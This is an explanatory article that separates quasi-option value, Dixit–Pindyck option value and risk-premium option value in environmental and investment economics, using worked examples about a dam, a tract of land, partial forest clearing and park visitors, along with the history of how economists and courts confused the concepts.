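# Quasi-option value, Dixit–Pindyck option value and risk aversion: how they differ and how arguments about AI mix them up

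## What are the three option values, and why are they confused?

In economics, *option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open. It matters most when someone must decide whether to take an irreversible step, such as damming a river or clearing an old forest, before the consequences are clear. Economists use the term for three quantities with different definitions. One comes from research on what people will pay to keep access to a park or a hospital, another from research on wild land that developers want, and the third from the theory of business investment. The three often differ in monetary value for the same decision, and one of them can be negative. Economists, courts and government agencies have nonetheless confused them. The term now also appears in arguments about how cautiously to develop artificial intelligence.

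### A valley and a dam

Suppose a government can dam a river and flood a valley to generate electricity. It can build now, or leave the valley alone and decide in ten years. Flooding the valley is an *irreversible choice* because undoing it later would be impossible or prohibitively expensive. Irreversibility comes in degrees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, gives the example of a cleared primary forest, which may grow back into a secondary forest that looks much the same but has a different ecology. Spending can also be irreversible, as when a company buys specialised equipment that it cannot easily use for anything else if conditions change.

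The government has a fair idea of what the electricity is worth, but the valley is harder to value because nobody knows everything that lives there. In the late 1970s, a search high in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico turned up a wild perennial relative of corn that is immune to several of the crop's major virus diseases. The resource economists Fisher and Hanemann (1989) point out in *Option Value* that ploughing up the land to plant a modern hybrid would have destroyed the potential benefit before anyone knew of it.

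An analyst who cannot know what the valley is worth can calculate its *expected value* by multiplying each possible worth by its probability and adding the results. A valley with an even chance of being worth $200 million or nothing has an expected value of $100 million. The analyst must also convert future sums into their present worth, which is called *discounting*. A later sum is worth less because money in hand can earn interest in the meantime. At 3 percent a year, $100 million in ten years is worth about $74 million today.

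The *net present value* (NPV) of the dam is the expected discounted value of building it now minus that of never building it. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the rule is to build if the NPV is positive.

A *risk-neutral* person ranks gambles purely by their expected payoff. The legal scholar Michael Livermore gives the usual example of how this differs from being *risk averse* in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, a 2013 article on offshore oil. A risk-averse person would rather have $10 for certain than an even chance of $20 or nothing, while a risk-neutral person would be equally happy with either.

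The remaining idea is the *value of information*, which is how much the expected result of the best plan rises when one can learn something before choosing. A survey of the valley's plants has this value if a finding could change the government's decision about the dam, and none otherwise.

### Four plans

In *What's the Option?* (2013), the economist Christian Traeger models the problem with only two periods. In the first period, the planner either develops the valley or leaves it alone. Development is permanent, but if the planner has left the valley alone, they can choose again in the second period. The planner learns the truth about the valley between the two periods. In the dam example, the first period is the next ten years and the second is everything after that.

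The valley's unknown worth is θ (theta), the first period's value is u₁, and the second period's value in today's money is u₂. Inside the brackets, 1 means flooded and 0 means not flooded. E means expected value, and max means the larger of two numbers. The government has four plans to compare.

| Plan | What the government does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Going now | Floods the valley today | V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)] |
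| Never | Leaves the valley alone for good | Vn(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)] |
| Postponing without learning | Leaves the valley alone today and chooses again in ten years, knowing no more than now | Vp(0) = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]} |
| Waiting with learning | Leaves the valley alone today, finds out what it is worth, then chooses | Vl(0) = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)}] |

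The small letters stand for never, postpone and learn. V(1) has no letter because once the valley is flooded, no choice remains that new information could change. In this notation, the NPV is V(1) − Vn(0).

Vp(0) and Vl(0) differ only in where the max is taken. A government that postpones without learning averages the value of each course over everything it does not know, then picks the course with the better average. If it will learn, it picks the better course in each case that might turn up, and Vl(0) is the average value of those choices.

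Anthony Fisher, who helped found this branch of economics, wrote in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that replacing uncertain future benefits with their expected values may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, had done it. Analysts who do this can postpone a decision, but they plan as though the next ten years will teach them nothing, even when research on the valley is already under way.

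The two-period model simplifies the problem. Real planners choose more than twice, they get evidence that shifts the odds without settling the matter, and developed land sometimes partly returns to the wild. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, uses a general model that allows for all of this. The choice is also all-or-nothing in the two-period model. According to Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, some of the standard conclusions need changing when a planner can develop any fraction of the land. The two-period model also assumes that the truth about the valley comes out whether or not the government builds, which will matter later. Fisher and Hanemann thought this reasonable for wild land, since people discover what a plant is good for by studying it, not by destroying its habitat. Despite these simplifications, the model is enough to distinguish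 the three option values.

### Where the three values come from

The oldest of the three comes from *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (Weisbrod 1964), which argues that closing a private park may be inefficient even if its owner charges every visitor the most they would pay and still can't cover the running costs. The owner collects nothing from people who would pay to keep the chance of a visit, including some who never go. Their money might cover the shortfall, so a public subsidy could make sense. The argument is strongest for things that people buy rarely and unpredictably, and that would be very expensive to restart after closing. Weisbrod's other examples were hospitals and city transit.

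Weisbrod called this "option demand". Economists soon connected it with natural areas, but they disagreed about whether option value was anything new. Reiling and Anderson (1980) recount the dispute in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. In 1967 an economist named Long called option value "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Consumer's surplus is what a good is worth to its buyer above its price, and Long argued that counting both would count the same value twice. Another economist, Lindsay, replied that people who pay for an option are buying relief from uncertainty, much as they do when they pay an insurance premium.

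That quarrel led to the definition now in use. *Risk-premium option value* is the most a person would pay in advance to keep a good available, minus the surplus that person can expect from it. Most writers call it "option value", but the longer label is useful here because the amount depends on the person's attitude to risk.

Ten years after Weisbrod, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher took up a different question in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), asking how a planner should treat wild land when development is permanent and its costs will become clearer with time. They found that a planner who ignores the prospect of learning undervalues preservation, and they called the missing amount *quasi-option value*. It is the value of learning more, assuming the land is still undeveloped when the information arrives.

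Arrow and Fisher (1974) wrote that an irreversible action can still be worth taking, and that its permanence only lowers the benefits, which are then weighed against costs as usual. Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He found that planners who replace uncertain values with expected ones choose the irreversible course too often, even if they are risk-neutral. He called this the "irreversibility effect".

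The third tradition began with firms' investment decisions. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, studied when a firm should make an irreversible investment while news about its returns is still coming in, and concluded that it should invest only when delay costs more than the information is worth. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought work of this kind to a wide audience in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994).

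One of Dixit and Pindyck's simplest cases is a factory that makes one widget per period forever. Next period the price of widgets will rise or fall permanently. If the firm builds today, its money is spent whichever way the price moves, but if it waits, it can see the new price before deciding. They compared the firm's position to owning a call option, which is the right, without the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. The *Dixit–Pindyck option value* is the highest value the firm can expect when it can invest now or wait and learn first, minus the highest value it can expect when it must choose between investing now and never investing.

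### How the names ran together

Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" on purpose. According to Fisher, the prefix was there to separate their idea from the older one, which was static, tied to risk aversion and sometimes negative. (Fisher credits the older idea to Cicchetti and Freeman, who wrote in 1971, while Graham-Tomasi credits Weisbrod, so even the family tree is in some dispute.)

Fisher gradually dropped the prefix "quasi". He and a Berkeley colleague, Michael Hanemann, still used it in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), which defended the concept against a critic who had confused it with the overall net benefit of preserving the land. Four years later they called the same quantity simply option value. By 1997 Fisher was omitting the prefix openly, "for simplicity", and remarking that the newer concept had been gaining favour at the older one's expense.

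Investment theorists also used the term "option value". Traeger describes the environmental and financial concepts as having developed independently until Dixit and Pindyck's book spread the financial one. An environmental economist who read "option value" in a journal in the late 1990s could therefore be looking at any of three quantities.

Quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value are also easy to confuse because they share several properties. Both concern irreversible choices with uncertain results, neither requires risk aversion, and neither falls below zero in the two-period model. Fisher concluded in 1997 that they were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not, and Traeger then worked out exactly how they are related.

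As early as 1980, Reiling and Anderson reported "considerable confusion" about option value. Some writers were already calling the newer idea the "true option value". Reiling and Anderson asked economists to keep "option value" for Weisbrod's concept and find other names for the rest. Within a few years Hanemann wrote *On reconciling different concepts of option value*, and Hanemann's 1989 article distinguished the Arrow, Fisher and Henry concept from both the general value of information and a version of option value in Bernanke's work.

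In 1989 a US federal appeals court, ruling on how to assess damage to natural resources, grouped option value with existence value, which is what people will pay to know that something exists. Livermore calls this a mistake, since people who pay to keep a park open are paying for a possible visit. Livermore found similar mistakes at federal agencies, including one in a 1995 decision on habitat for the Mexican spotted owl, and in legal scholarship, including an earlier book that Livermore co-wrote.

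That clean-up is incomplete, though. Livermore separates non-use value, Weisbrod's kind of option value and "real option value", but the last combines Arrow and Fisher's concept with Dixit and Pindyck's. The OECD chapter comes closer. It lists all three option values, calls their shared name confusing, and reports Traeger's finding that quasi-option value and the financial concept are distinct, but its conclusion treats the two as the same.

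## What does quasi-option value measure?

A planner who replaces uncertain future amounts with their averages undervalues waiting when research will soon reveal the actual amounts. Quasi-option value is the size of that error, and we can calculate it with a small example.

### A piece of land

Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper uses a model with two possible futures. Suppose that developing a tract of land pays 10 immediately (say, in millions of today's dollars). Later it pays another 40 with probability 0.7, or loses 60 with probability 0.3 because the wild species on the land prove to be valuable. These amounts are relative to leaving the land alone, which is worth 0. Biologists will learn which future is the real one before the second period, whether or not the planner develops the land.

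| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Going now, V(1) | 10 + (0.7 × 40) − (0.3 × 60) | 20 |
| Never, Vn(0) | nothing gained or lost | 0 |
| Postponing without learning, Vp(0) | the larger of 0 and (0.7 × 40) − (0.3 × 60) | 10 |
| Waiting with learning, Vl(0) | (0.7 × 40) + (0.3 × 0) | 28 |

The planner gives up the immediate 10 by postponing, whether or not they learn anything. If they learn nothing, they still expect development to yield 10 on average in the second period, so they develop. If they learn which future they face, they develop in the good one and leave the land alone in the bad one.

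A planner who works with averages compares 20 for going now with 10 for postponing, and develops the land. The correct comparison is between 20 and 28, so the planner should wait. The 20 was right all along, because learning can't change the value of going now. The whole mistake is in the value of waiting, which the planner put 18 too low. That 18 is the quasi-option value:

QOV = Vl(0) − Vp(0) = 28 − 10 = 18

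The quasi-option value also equals the loss of 60 multiplied by its probability of 0.3, because a planner who postpones without learning will develop in the second period and risk that loss, while one who learns first will always avoid it. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, gives the general result for two possible futures. When development pays on average, the quasi-option value equals the expected loss from developing in the future where the planner would want to undo it.

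### The charge on development

Fisher and Hanemann present the same quantity as the charge on development that would lead a planner who ignores the prospect of learning to make the right decision. Economists call this a shadow tax because it exists only in the planner's calculations.

If the charge is T, the planner compares V(1) − T with Vp(0). The charge does its job if waiting then comes out ahead, or behind, by exactly the true margin:

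Vp(0) − [V(1) − T] = Vl(0) − V(1)

V(1) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves T = Vl(0) − Vp(0).

A charge of 18 reduces the value of going now from 20 to 2. The planner compares that with 10 for postponing and waits. The margin of 8 equals the true margin between waiting, worth 28, and going now, worth 20. A charge of 12 would also have stopped the planner here, but it would fail in other cases. If development paid 15 immediately, going now would be worth 25, still less than the 28 from waiting. A charge of 12 would cut that 25 to 13, and the planner would wrongly go ahead. The charge of 18 gives the right answer whatever the immediate payoff is.

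Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, reach the same amount with a subsidy for preservation. Adding 18 to the 10 for postponing gives 28, the true value of waiting. The planner makes the same decision with either a tax on development or a subsidy for preservation.

### Why it is never negative

A planner who will learn which future is real, but decides in advance to ignore the news and do what they would have done without it, gets Vp(0). A planner who uses the news can't do worse, because in each future they pick the better of developing and leaving the land alone. The average value of those choices is Vl(0), so Vl(0) is at least as large as Vp(0). Fisher and Hanemann proved this in 1989 with Jensen's inequality, a theorem about the averages of curved functions. Their proof assumes that the news arrives whether or not anyone develops the land.

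Quasi-option value is zero when the news could not change the decision. If the later payoff were certain to be positive, though of unknown size, the planner would develop in the second period whatever the biologists reported. If it were certain to be negative, the planner would leave the land alone whatever they reported. Likewise, in the more general models that Graham-Tomasi surveyed in 1993, the prospect of better information changes the planner's behaviour only if some of the possible news is good and some bad.

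Between those extremes, the amount depends on how close the decision is. If the good future has a probability of only 0.5, development loses 10 on average in the second period, so a planner who postponed and then decided on the average alone would never develop. Learning then has a different use. It lets the planner gain 40 half the time, so the quasi-option value is 20. In this example, the quasi-option value is always the smaller of the expected gain from the good future and the expected loss from the bad one. It peaks at 24, when the good future has a probability of 0.6 and the expected gain and loss are equal. At a probability of 0.95 it falls to 3, because the planner is nearly sure that development will be worthwhile.

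Quasi-option value also depends on the spread of the results. Suppose the later payoffs are +70 and −130 instead of +40 and −60, with the same probabilities. The average is still 10, so going now is still worth 20, and a planner who works with averages sees no difference between the two tracts. But the quasi-option value rises from 18 to 39.

### A positive value doesn't always mean "wait"

If the immediate payoff rises from 10 to 25 and everything else stays the same, developing the land now is worth 35. Waiting with learning is still worth 28 and postponing without learning is still worth 10, so the quasi-option value is still 18. But the planner should develop now, because waiting would avoid an expected loss of 18 and give up a certain payoff of 25.

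In this example, the planner can compare the immediate payoff directly with the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann show that this works whenever development pays on average in the second period. The planner should develop now only if the immediate payoff is greater than the quasi-option value, so a payoff of 10 is too small and 25 is enough.

Fisher and Hanemann applied this rule to the wild relative of corn from the Sierra de Manantlán, which might have helped breeders produce a crop that farmers needn't replant every year. They assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion, and a 90 percent chance that developing it would, with a maximum of $7 billion. On average, development was worth $3.111 billion in the second period and preservation $0.763 billion. A planner using only those averages would develop the land for any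 immediate gain, however small. With quasi-option value included, the immediate gain would have to exceed $0.328 billion. Fisher and Hanemann acknowledge that the inputs are partly hypothetical, but the example illustrates that preservation can have a substantial quasi-option value even when it is unlikely to bring any benefit and development is worth far more on average.

Comparing the quasi-option value with the NPV instead of the immediate payoff can give the wrong answer. In the original example the NPV is 20 and the quasi-option value is 18, which seems to favour going now, although waiting is better by 8. The comparison leaves out the simple option value, which is what the planner gains from being able to develop later even without learning anything. Here it is 10. Traeger gives the full rule:

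Go now only if NPV > QOV + SOV

With an immediate payoff of 10, the NPV is 20. This is less than the sum of the quasi-option value (18) and the simple option value (10), so the planner should wait. With an immediate payoff of 25, the NPV is 35 and the planner should go ahead. An NPV below the quasi-option value is enough to rule out going ahead now, but if the NPV is above it, the planner has to compare the NPV with the sum of both option values.

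Going now can also be the better plan when waiting forgoes no immediate payoff, because waiting delays the gains. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so its NPV is 1. A planner who waits to learn the return will invest only if it is 4, which gives them a 50 percent chance of gaining 3 a period later. If a gain next period is worth 90 percent of the same gain today, waiting is worth 1.35, more than going now. If it is worth only 50 percent, waiting is worth 0.75, less than going now. The quasi-option value is positive in both cases, at 0.45 and 0.25.

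### Freeman's mistake

Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, argued that quasi-option value could be negative even when learning doesn't depend on development. Freeman used a model much like Arrow and Fisher's and also seemed to doubt that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for postponing development.

Fisher and Hanemann traced the disagreement to what Freeman subtracted. Freeman correctly started with the value of waiting with learning, Vl(0), but subtracted the value of going ahead now, V(1), instead of the value of postponing without learning, Vp(0). The result, Vl(0) − V(1), is the net benefit of preserving the land for now, whereas quasi-option value is Vl(0) − Vp(0).

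| Immediate payoff | Net benefit of waiting, Vl(0) − V(1) | Quasi-option value, Vl(0) − Vp(0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 − 20 = 8 | 28 − 10 = 18 |
| 25 | 28 − 35 = −7 | 28 − 10 = 18 |

The net benefit of waiting is negative whenever the planner should go ahead now, so its sign determines whether to wait. Quasi-option value only corrects one of the numbers used in that decision, so it doesn't change when the immediate payoff changes.

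Fisher and Hanemann also defended the claim that learning strengthens the case for postponing, and showed that it holds even when developing now is the right decision. If the immediate payoff is 25, a planner who ignores learning thinks developing now is better by 25, when it is better by only 7. If the payoff is 10, the same planner thinks developing now is better by 10, when it is worse by 8. The planner overestimates the advantage of developing now by 18 in both cases, but makes the wrong decision only in the second. A positive quasi-option value is therefore consistent with developing now, as Arrow and Fisher had said from the start.

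### Information that is worth something only if one waits

The 18 in the example is a value of information, but only for a planner who has already decided to leave the land undeveloped for now. Hanemann worked this out in a 1982 working paper, which became a journal article in 1989. The ordinary value of information has no such condition, and the best plan, with or without learning, may be to go now:

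Value of information = max{V(1), Vl(0)} − max{V(1), Vp(0)}

Fisher and Hanemann go through the three possible cases, each of which corresponds to a different immediate payoff in the land example. The payoff in the first row below is negative, as when the planner has to pay for roads and clearing before the land earns anything.

| Immediate payoff | Going now | Postponing without learning | Waiting with learning | QOV | Value of information |
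|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | 10 | 28 | 18 | 28 − 10 = 18 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 28 | 18 | 28 − 20 = 8 |
| 25 | 35 | 10 | 28 | 18 | 35 − 35 = 0 |

When the immediate payoff is −5, the planner would postpone whether or not they expected to learn, so the two values are equal. When it is 10, the planner would go ahead if they did not expect to learn, and would get 20, so learning improves the outcome by only 8. When it is 25, the planner goes ahead in any case and does not use the biologists' findings, so the value of information is zero. These are the only three cases, because learning can only add to the value of waiting, so a planner who would postpone without it would also postpone with it.

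The difference matters to anyone paying for research. Suppose the biologists will study the land only if the planner pays them. A planner committed to waiting should be willing to pay up to 18. A planner still free to develop should pay no more than 8 if the immediate payoff is 10, and nothing if it is 25. The OECD's definition of quasi-option value, "the value of information secured by delaying a decision", is accurate, but readers can easily overlook the part about delay and conclude that the study is worth 18 in every case.

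Economists often estimate the value of a natural area by asking members of the public what they would pay to protect it, a method called contingent valuation. Fisher and Hanemann suggested a different question, with the condition built in, for the official in charge of the land. It asks how much the official would pay for information about the land's future benefits, assuming that it is not developed now. They conceded that this was more complicated than the usual survey question, and wrote that it suited a sophisticated decision maker better than the general public.

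Conrad (1979), in *Information, Option, and Existence Value*, traced both option value and existence value back to the expected value of perfect information, which is what it would be worth to learn the truth for certain. Before Hanemann's result, Conrad (1980), in *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information*, dropped the condition and treated quasi-option value and the value of information as equivalent. He gave a numerical example in which they were equal. Graham-Tomasi found that they were equal because Conrad had implicitly assumed that the planner would not develop in the first period, with or without learning. This is the case in the first row of the table, the only one of the three rows where the two values are equal.

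The value of information in the overall problem is at most the quasi-option value. Replacing Vp(0) with Vl(0) in the formula raises one of the two numbers inside the brackets by exactly the quasi-option value, so the larger of the two can't rise by more than that. Fisher and Krutilla, who credit Hanemann with the idea of a conditional value, state the inequality in this direction, and so do Fisher and Hanemann in 1989. The abstract of Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* has probably also misled some readers, because it describes this option value as "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information in the overall problem. Most people would take that to mean that quasi-option value can't be larger than the value of information, but the abstract is correct only if "bounded" means bounded from below.

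### When the planner can develop part of the land

In all the examples so far, the planner develops the whole tract or none of it, because the examples assume that benefits are proportional to the area developed. If one hectare is worth developing under that assumption, so are all the others. On real land, benefits are rarely proportional to area. The first hectares a planner develops are usually the most profitable, so the best plan may be to develop a third of the tract and preserve the rest.

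Partial development weakens the argument because it leaves something to decide. A planner who has developed half the land can still use new information when choosing what to do with the other half. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, derived a correction that covers such cases while studying pollution control. For a planner who might develop a share d of the land now, it works out as:

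Charge = [Vl(0) − Vp(0)] − [Vl(d) − Vp(d)]

The first bracket is the value of learning if the planner leaves all the land undeveloped, which is the familiar quasi-option value. The second is the value of learning if they develop the share d. If they develop everything, the second bracket is zero and the charge is the same as before. Neither bracket can be negative, by the argument already given, but their difference can be negative.

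Suppose a planner can clear none, half or all of a forest. If it is still untouched in the next period, it will be worth 10 for certain as a park. If it is half cleared by then, it will be worth 8 if tourism does better than farming and nothing if farming does better. If it is fully cleared, it will be worth 8 if farming does better and nothing if tourism does. Tourism and farming are equally likely to do better. Clearing half now brings in 5, and clearing all of it now brings in nothing.

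| Cleared now | Immediate payoff | Later value without learning | Later value with learning | Total without learning | Total with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half | 5 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| All | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The planner should leave the forest untouched if they won't learn anything new, but clear half of it if they will. If the planner keeps the whole forest, the park is the best choice whatever the news is, so the news has no value and the quasi-option value is zero. Once half the trees are gone, the news helps the planner decide whether to stop or clear the rest. The correct charge on clearing half the forest is −4, which is a subsidy.

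The example assumes that the value of one half of the forest depends on what happens to the other. Fisher and Krutilla noted that the usual result still holds if a planner can divide the land into parcels whose benefits are independent. The all-or-nothing argument then applies to each parcel, and a planner who expects to learn develops no more parcels than one who doesn't. They thought it plausible that planners could divide a large or varied area, but were less confident that the parcels' benefits would be independent.

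Graham-Tomasi showed in 1985 that the result also holds in a model with diminishing returns, where the benefits in each period depend only on how much land is developed and how much is wild. In this model, the prospect of learning never increases development in the first period, and reduces it if there is a real chance of finding out that the planner has developed too much. In the 1993 survey, Graham-Tomasi extended the result to many periods and to resources such as forests and fossil fuels, but warned that it can fail without restrictions of this kind. A later paper, *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade consumption between periods.

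Two definitions that had seemed interchangeable can also give different amounts when partial development is possible. One is the value of learning for a planner who waits, Vl(0) − Vp(0), which is a single amount for the whole tract. The other is the charge on each additional hectare that would lead a planner who ignores learning to develop the right area. The amounts are the same when the choice is all or nothing, because there is only one "unit" to develop. Hanemann concluded that the concept was not well defined when partial development is possible. Graham-Tomasi disagreed, and in 1985 proposed keeping "quasi-option value" for the first quantity and calling the second a "quasi-option tax". By 1993 Graham-Tomasi argued instead that the charge should be called quasi-option value. The 1993 survey's statement that quasi-option value may be positive or negative therefore does not contradict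 Fisher and Hanemann, whose quantity is never negative.

The timing of the damage can raise the same difficulty as partial development. Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper is about an authority deciding whether to control the pollution of a lake, where the irreversible mistake is failing to act. If one more period of pollution would make later controls pointless, the authority has reached what they call a critical period. Later news is then worth nothing to an authority that has let the pollution continue, so the prospect of learning clearly favours controlling it now. If the damage would take two more periods to become irreversible, an authority that does nothing now can still respond to news that arrives before the deadline. Learning then has some value whether or not the authority acts now, and which choice it favours depends on further details.

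Fisher and Hanemann add that a period can be critical for economic as well as physical reasons. A steel mill beside the lake could become a bowling alley, which wouldn't pollute, but what matters is whether the authority expects that converting it could ever be worthwhile. The lake's trout might also die out without the period being critical, if the authority cares much more about other things. They guess that information will usually be worth more to an authority that has controlled the pollution, but think this has to be established case by case.

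## Is quasi-option value a premium for avoiding risk?

Quasi-option value does not require risk aversion, though risk aversion can change its size. The planner in the land example was risk-neutral, and learning was still worth 18 to them if they waited. The older concept of option value, which grew out of Weisbrod's argument about the private park, does depend on attitudes to risk. Economists argued for more than a decade about whether it was always positive, and found that it can be positive or negative.

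### Paying for the chance of a visit

Suppose Ada and Ben each have an income of 100 and an even chance of wanting to visit a park next year. For Ada, a visit would be a treat, as good as an extra 30 of income. Ben has a lung condition that may flare up. The park's air would cure a flare-up, which without the park would be as bad as losing 30 of income.

Each of them will pay up to 30 to get in if they want to visit when the time comes, and nothing otherwise. Their *expected surplus* from the park is therefore 15 each. The *option price* is the most each would pay now to guarantee that the park will be open, with no refund if they never go. Risk-premium option value is the option price minus the expected surplus.

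A risk-neutral Ada or Ben would pay exactly 15, so the option value would be zero. Now suppose they are risk averse and value money by its logarithm. An extra dollar then matters less the more they already have, and an even gamble between two amounts is worth the square root of their product. An even chance of 130 or 100 is worth √13,000, or about 114, slightly less than the average of 115.

Without the park, Ada has 100 whatever happens. With the park, after paying a fee P, she has an even chance of 130 − P or 100 − P. She will pay up to 13.9, which solves (130 − P)(100 − P) = 100². Without the park, Ben has an even chance of 70 or 100, which is worth √7,000, or 83.7, to him. With the park, he has 100 − P for certain, so he will pay up to 16.3.

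| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Park open, wants to visit | 130 | 100 |
| Park closed, wants to visit | 100 | 70 |
| Doesn't want to visit | 100 | 100 |
| Expected surplus | 15 | 15 |
| Option price | 13.9 | 16.3 |
| Risk-premium option value | −1.1 | +1.3 |

Ada and Ben are equally risk averse, and the park gives both the same expected surplus, but it makes Ada's future more variable and Ben's less so. Ada pays the fee even in the year when she gets no treat, which is when she can least spare the money. Ben is buying insurance, which is what Lindsay thought everyone who pays for an option was doing.

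### A dispute over the sign

The sign of option value mattered because a constant sign could have saved analysts a great deal of work. They can often estimate expected surplus from people's behaviour, whereas finding out option prices usually takes an expensive survey. Graham-Tomasi (1985) explains in *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value* that a sign that never changed would give analysts a one-way test. If option value were always positive, any park that passed a cost-benefit test on expected surplus would also pass on option price.

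Byerlee put the question into formal terms in 1971 and concluded that a risk-averse person might pay less than the expected surplus. In Byerlee's set-up, someone who doesn't buy the option and later wants the good is no worse off than before. That describes Ada. Cicchetti and Freeman (1971), in *Option Demand and Consumer Surplus*, objected that Byerlee had left out the loss people suffer when they want the good and can't have it. They concluded that option value is positive for anyone who is risk averse and unsure of wanting the good. (This is the Freeman who later argued that quasi-option value could be negative.)

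To reach that result, Cicchetti and Freeman had to compare a person's satisfaction when they want the park with their satisfaction when they don't. They assumed that if the park is open, the person is equally well off in both cases. Ben fits this assumption, since the park restores him to 100. Reiling and Anderson called the assumption "a giant leap of faith", though they found Byerlee's no better.

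Schmalensee (1972), in *Option demand and consumer's surplus*, dropped the assumption and found that option value can be positive or negative, depending on a person's preferences and circumstances. Bohm confirmed this in 1975. But nobody had explained exactly why Cicchetti and Freeman got a definite answer until Anderson (1980), in *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, did so. (This is not the Anderson who wrote with Reiling.)

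Anderson's argument starts from an inequality that holds for any risk-averse person:

Option price ≥ (p₁m₁S₁ + p₂m₂S₂) / (p₁m₁ + p₂m₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of wanting and not wanting the park. In each case, S₁ and S₂ are the surpluses, and m₁ and m₂ are what an extra dollar would be worth to the person after paying the option price. The right-hand side is an average of the surpluses that gives more weight to the case in which an extra dollar is worth more.

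Ben has 83.7 in both situations, so money matters equally to him in each. The weights cancel, the right-hand side is his expected surplus of 15, and his option value can't be negative. Ada has 116.1 if she visits and 86.1 if she doesn't, so her surplus of 30 comes when money matters less to her. The right-hand side is only 12.8, so her option price could be below 15.

Cicchetti and Freeman's result holds only if everyone is like Ben. Anderson showed that they had made two assumptions, one of them unstated. The first is that people are equally well off in every situation if the park is open and their income is the same. The second is that their income is the same in every situation. Together, these assumptions in effect guarantee the buyer of the option a level of well-being. Anderson thought the mathematics "impeccably correct" but pointed out that very few real investments offer such a guarantee.

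In 1982 Bishop tried removing the uncertainty about what people will want, leaving them unsure only whether it will be available. Suppose Ben is certain that he'll need the park, but it has an even chance of closing unless the government protects it. The arithmetic is the same as before, so he will pay 16.3 for protection, more than his expected surplus of 15. Bishop showed that option value is positive in cases of this kind.

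Freeman replied that this was only one kind of uncertain supply. A project might instead offer an uncertain improvement, such as an even chance of a new park where there is none. For Ada, if she is sure to want it, the numbers are again 13.9 and 15. Graham-Tomasi and Myers (1989), in *On Supply Side Option Value*, found that the answer can depend on whether the analyst asks what people would demand for giving up such a project or what they would pay to get it. The sum they would demand is never more than the project's expected value to them (Ada would want 14.0). The sum they would pay may be more or less than their expected surplus, and the analyst needs further assumptions about their preferences to say which.

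### What should the analyst count?

Because the sign was unsettled, Schmalensee recommended using expected surplus as the best approximation, since it would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. Bohm preferred option price, because expected surplus can't be calculated without knowing the probability that each consumer will want the good, and nobody knows it. Graham-Tomasi and Myers add a good argument against Schmalensee's advice. Not knowing the direction of an error doesn't make the error random, so there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

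Daniel Graham asked why the analyst should consider only these two amounts. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis under Uncertainty* (1981) and a 1984 reply to critics, he considered every combination of payments that would leave a person exactly as well off as without the project, including payments that depend on what happens. Ada would accept any pair in which (130 − payment if she visits) × (100 − payment if she doesn't) = 10,000. One such pair is a flat fee of 13.9, and another is a gate charge of 30 with nothing to pay if she stays at home.

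Graham called the pair with the highest expected value the "fair bet" point. For Ada it is the gate charge, which brings in 15 on average. For Ben it is the flat fee of 16.3, because a gate charge of 30 would bring in only 15 on average. The gap between option price and expected surplus therefore comes from the terms of payment.

Which amount to use depends on the kind of risk. If thousands of people decide independently whether to visit, the government can predict its total receipts almost exactly, so Graham would use the expected value of the fair bet point. If the risk is the same for everyone, as with a dam that is worth more to all the local farmers in a dry year, it doesn't average out across people. In that case, if the people affected are similar and the cost is certain, Graham would use option price.

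Mendelsohn and Strang objected that if a government could collect payments that depend on events, it could sell people insurance without building anything. Graham replied that without the project there would be nothing to insure. He also thought such payments were less unusual than they sound. Visitors to Yellowstone pay taxes plus an entry charge, and farmers who draw more water in dry years pay more for it.

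Arrow and Lind had already raised a more basic doubt in 1970. They argued that if a public project's costs and benefits are spread over enough people, each person's share of the risk is tiny, and the government should act as though it were risk-neutral. The risk premium then disappears, and so does option value. Schmalensee answered that the benefits of public projects usually go to a small part of society, for whom the risk may be substantial. A park's costs are spread thinly over taxpayers, but Ben bears the whole risk to his lungs, so Schmalensee seems right about cases like his.

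According to *Option Price and Option Value*, a chapter in a textbook on cost-benefit analysis, economists now generally regard option price as the correct measure in theory, although analysts almost always use expected values in practice. On this view, risk-premium option value is the error an analyst makes by using expected surplus instead of option price.

### A value that needs no risk aversion

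Quasi-option value corrects a different error. The planner in the land example ignored information that would arrive later. Changing the assumptions affects the two corrections differently.

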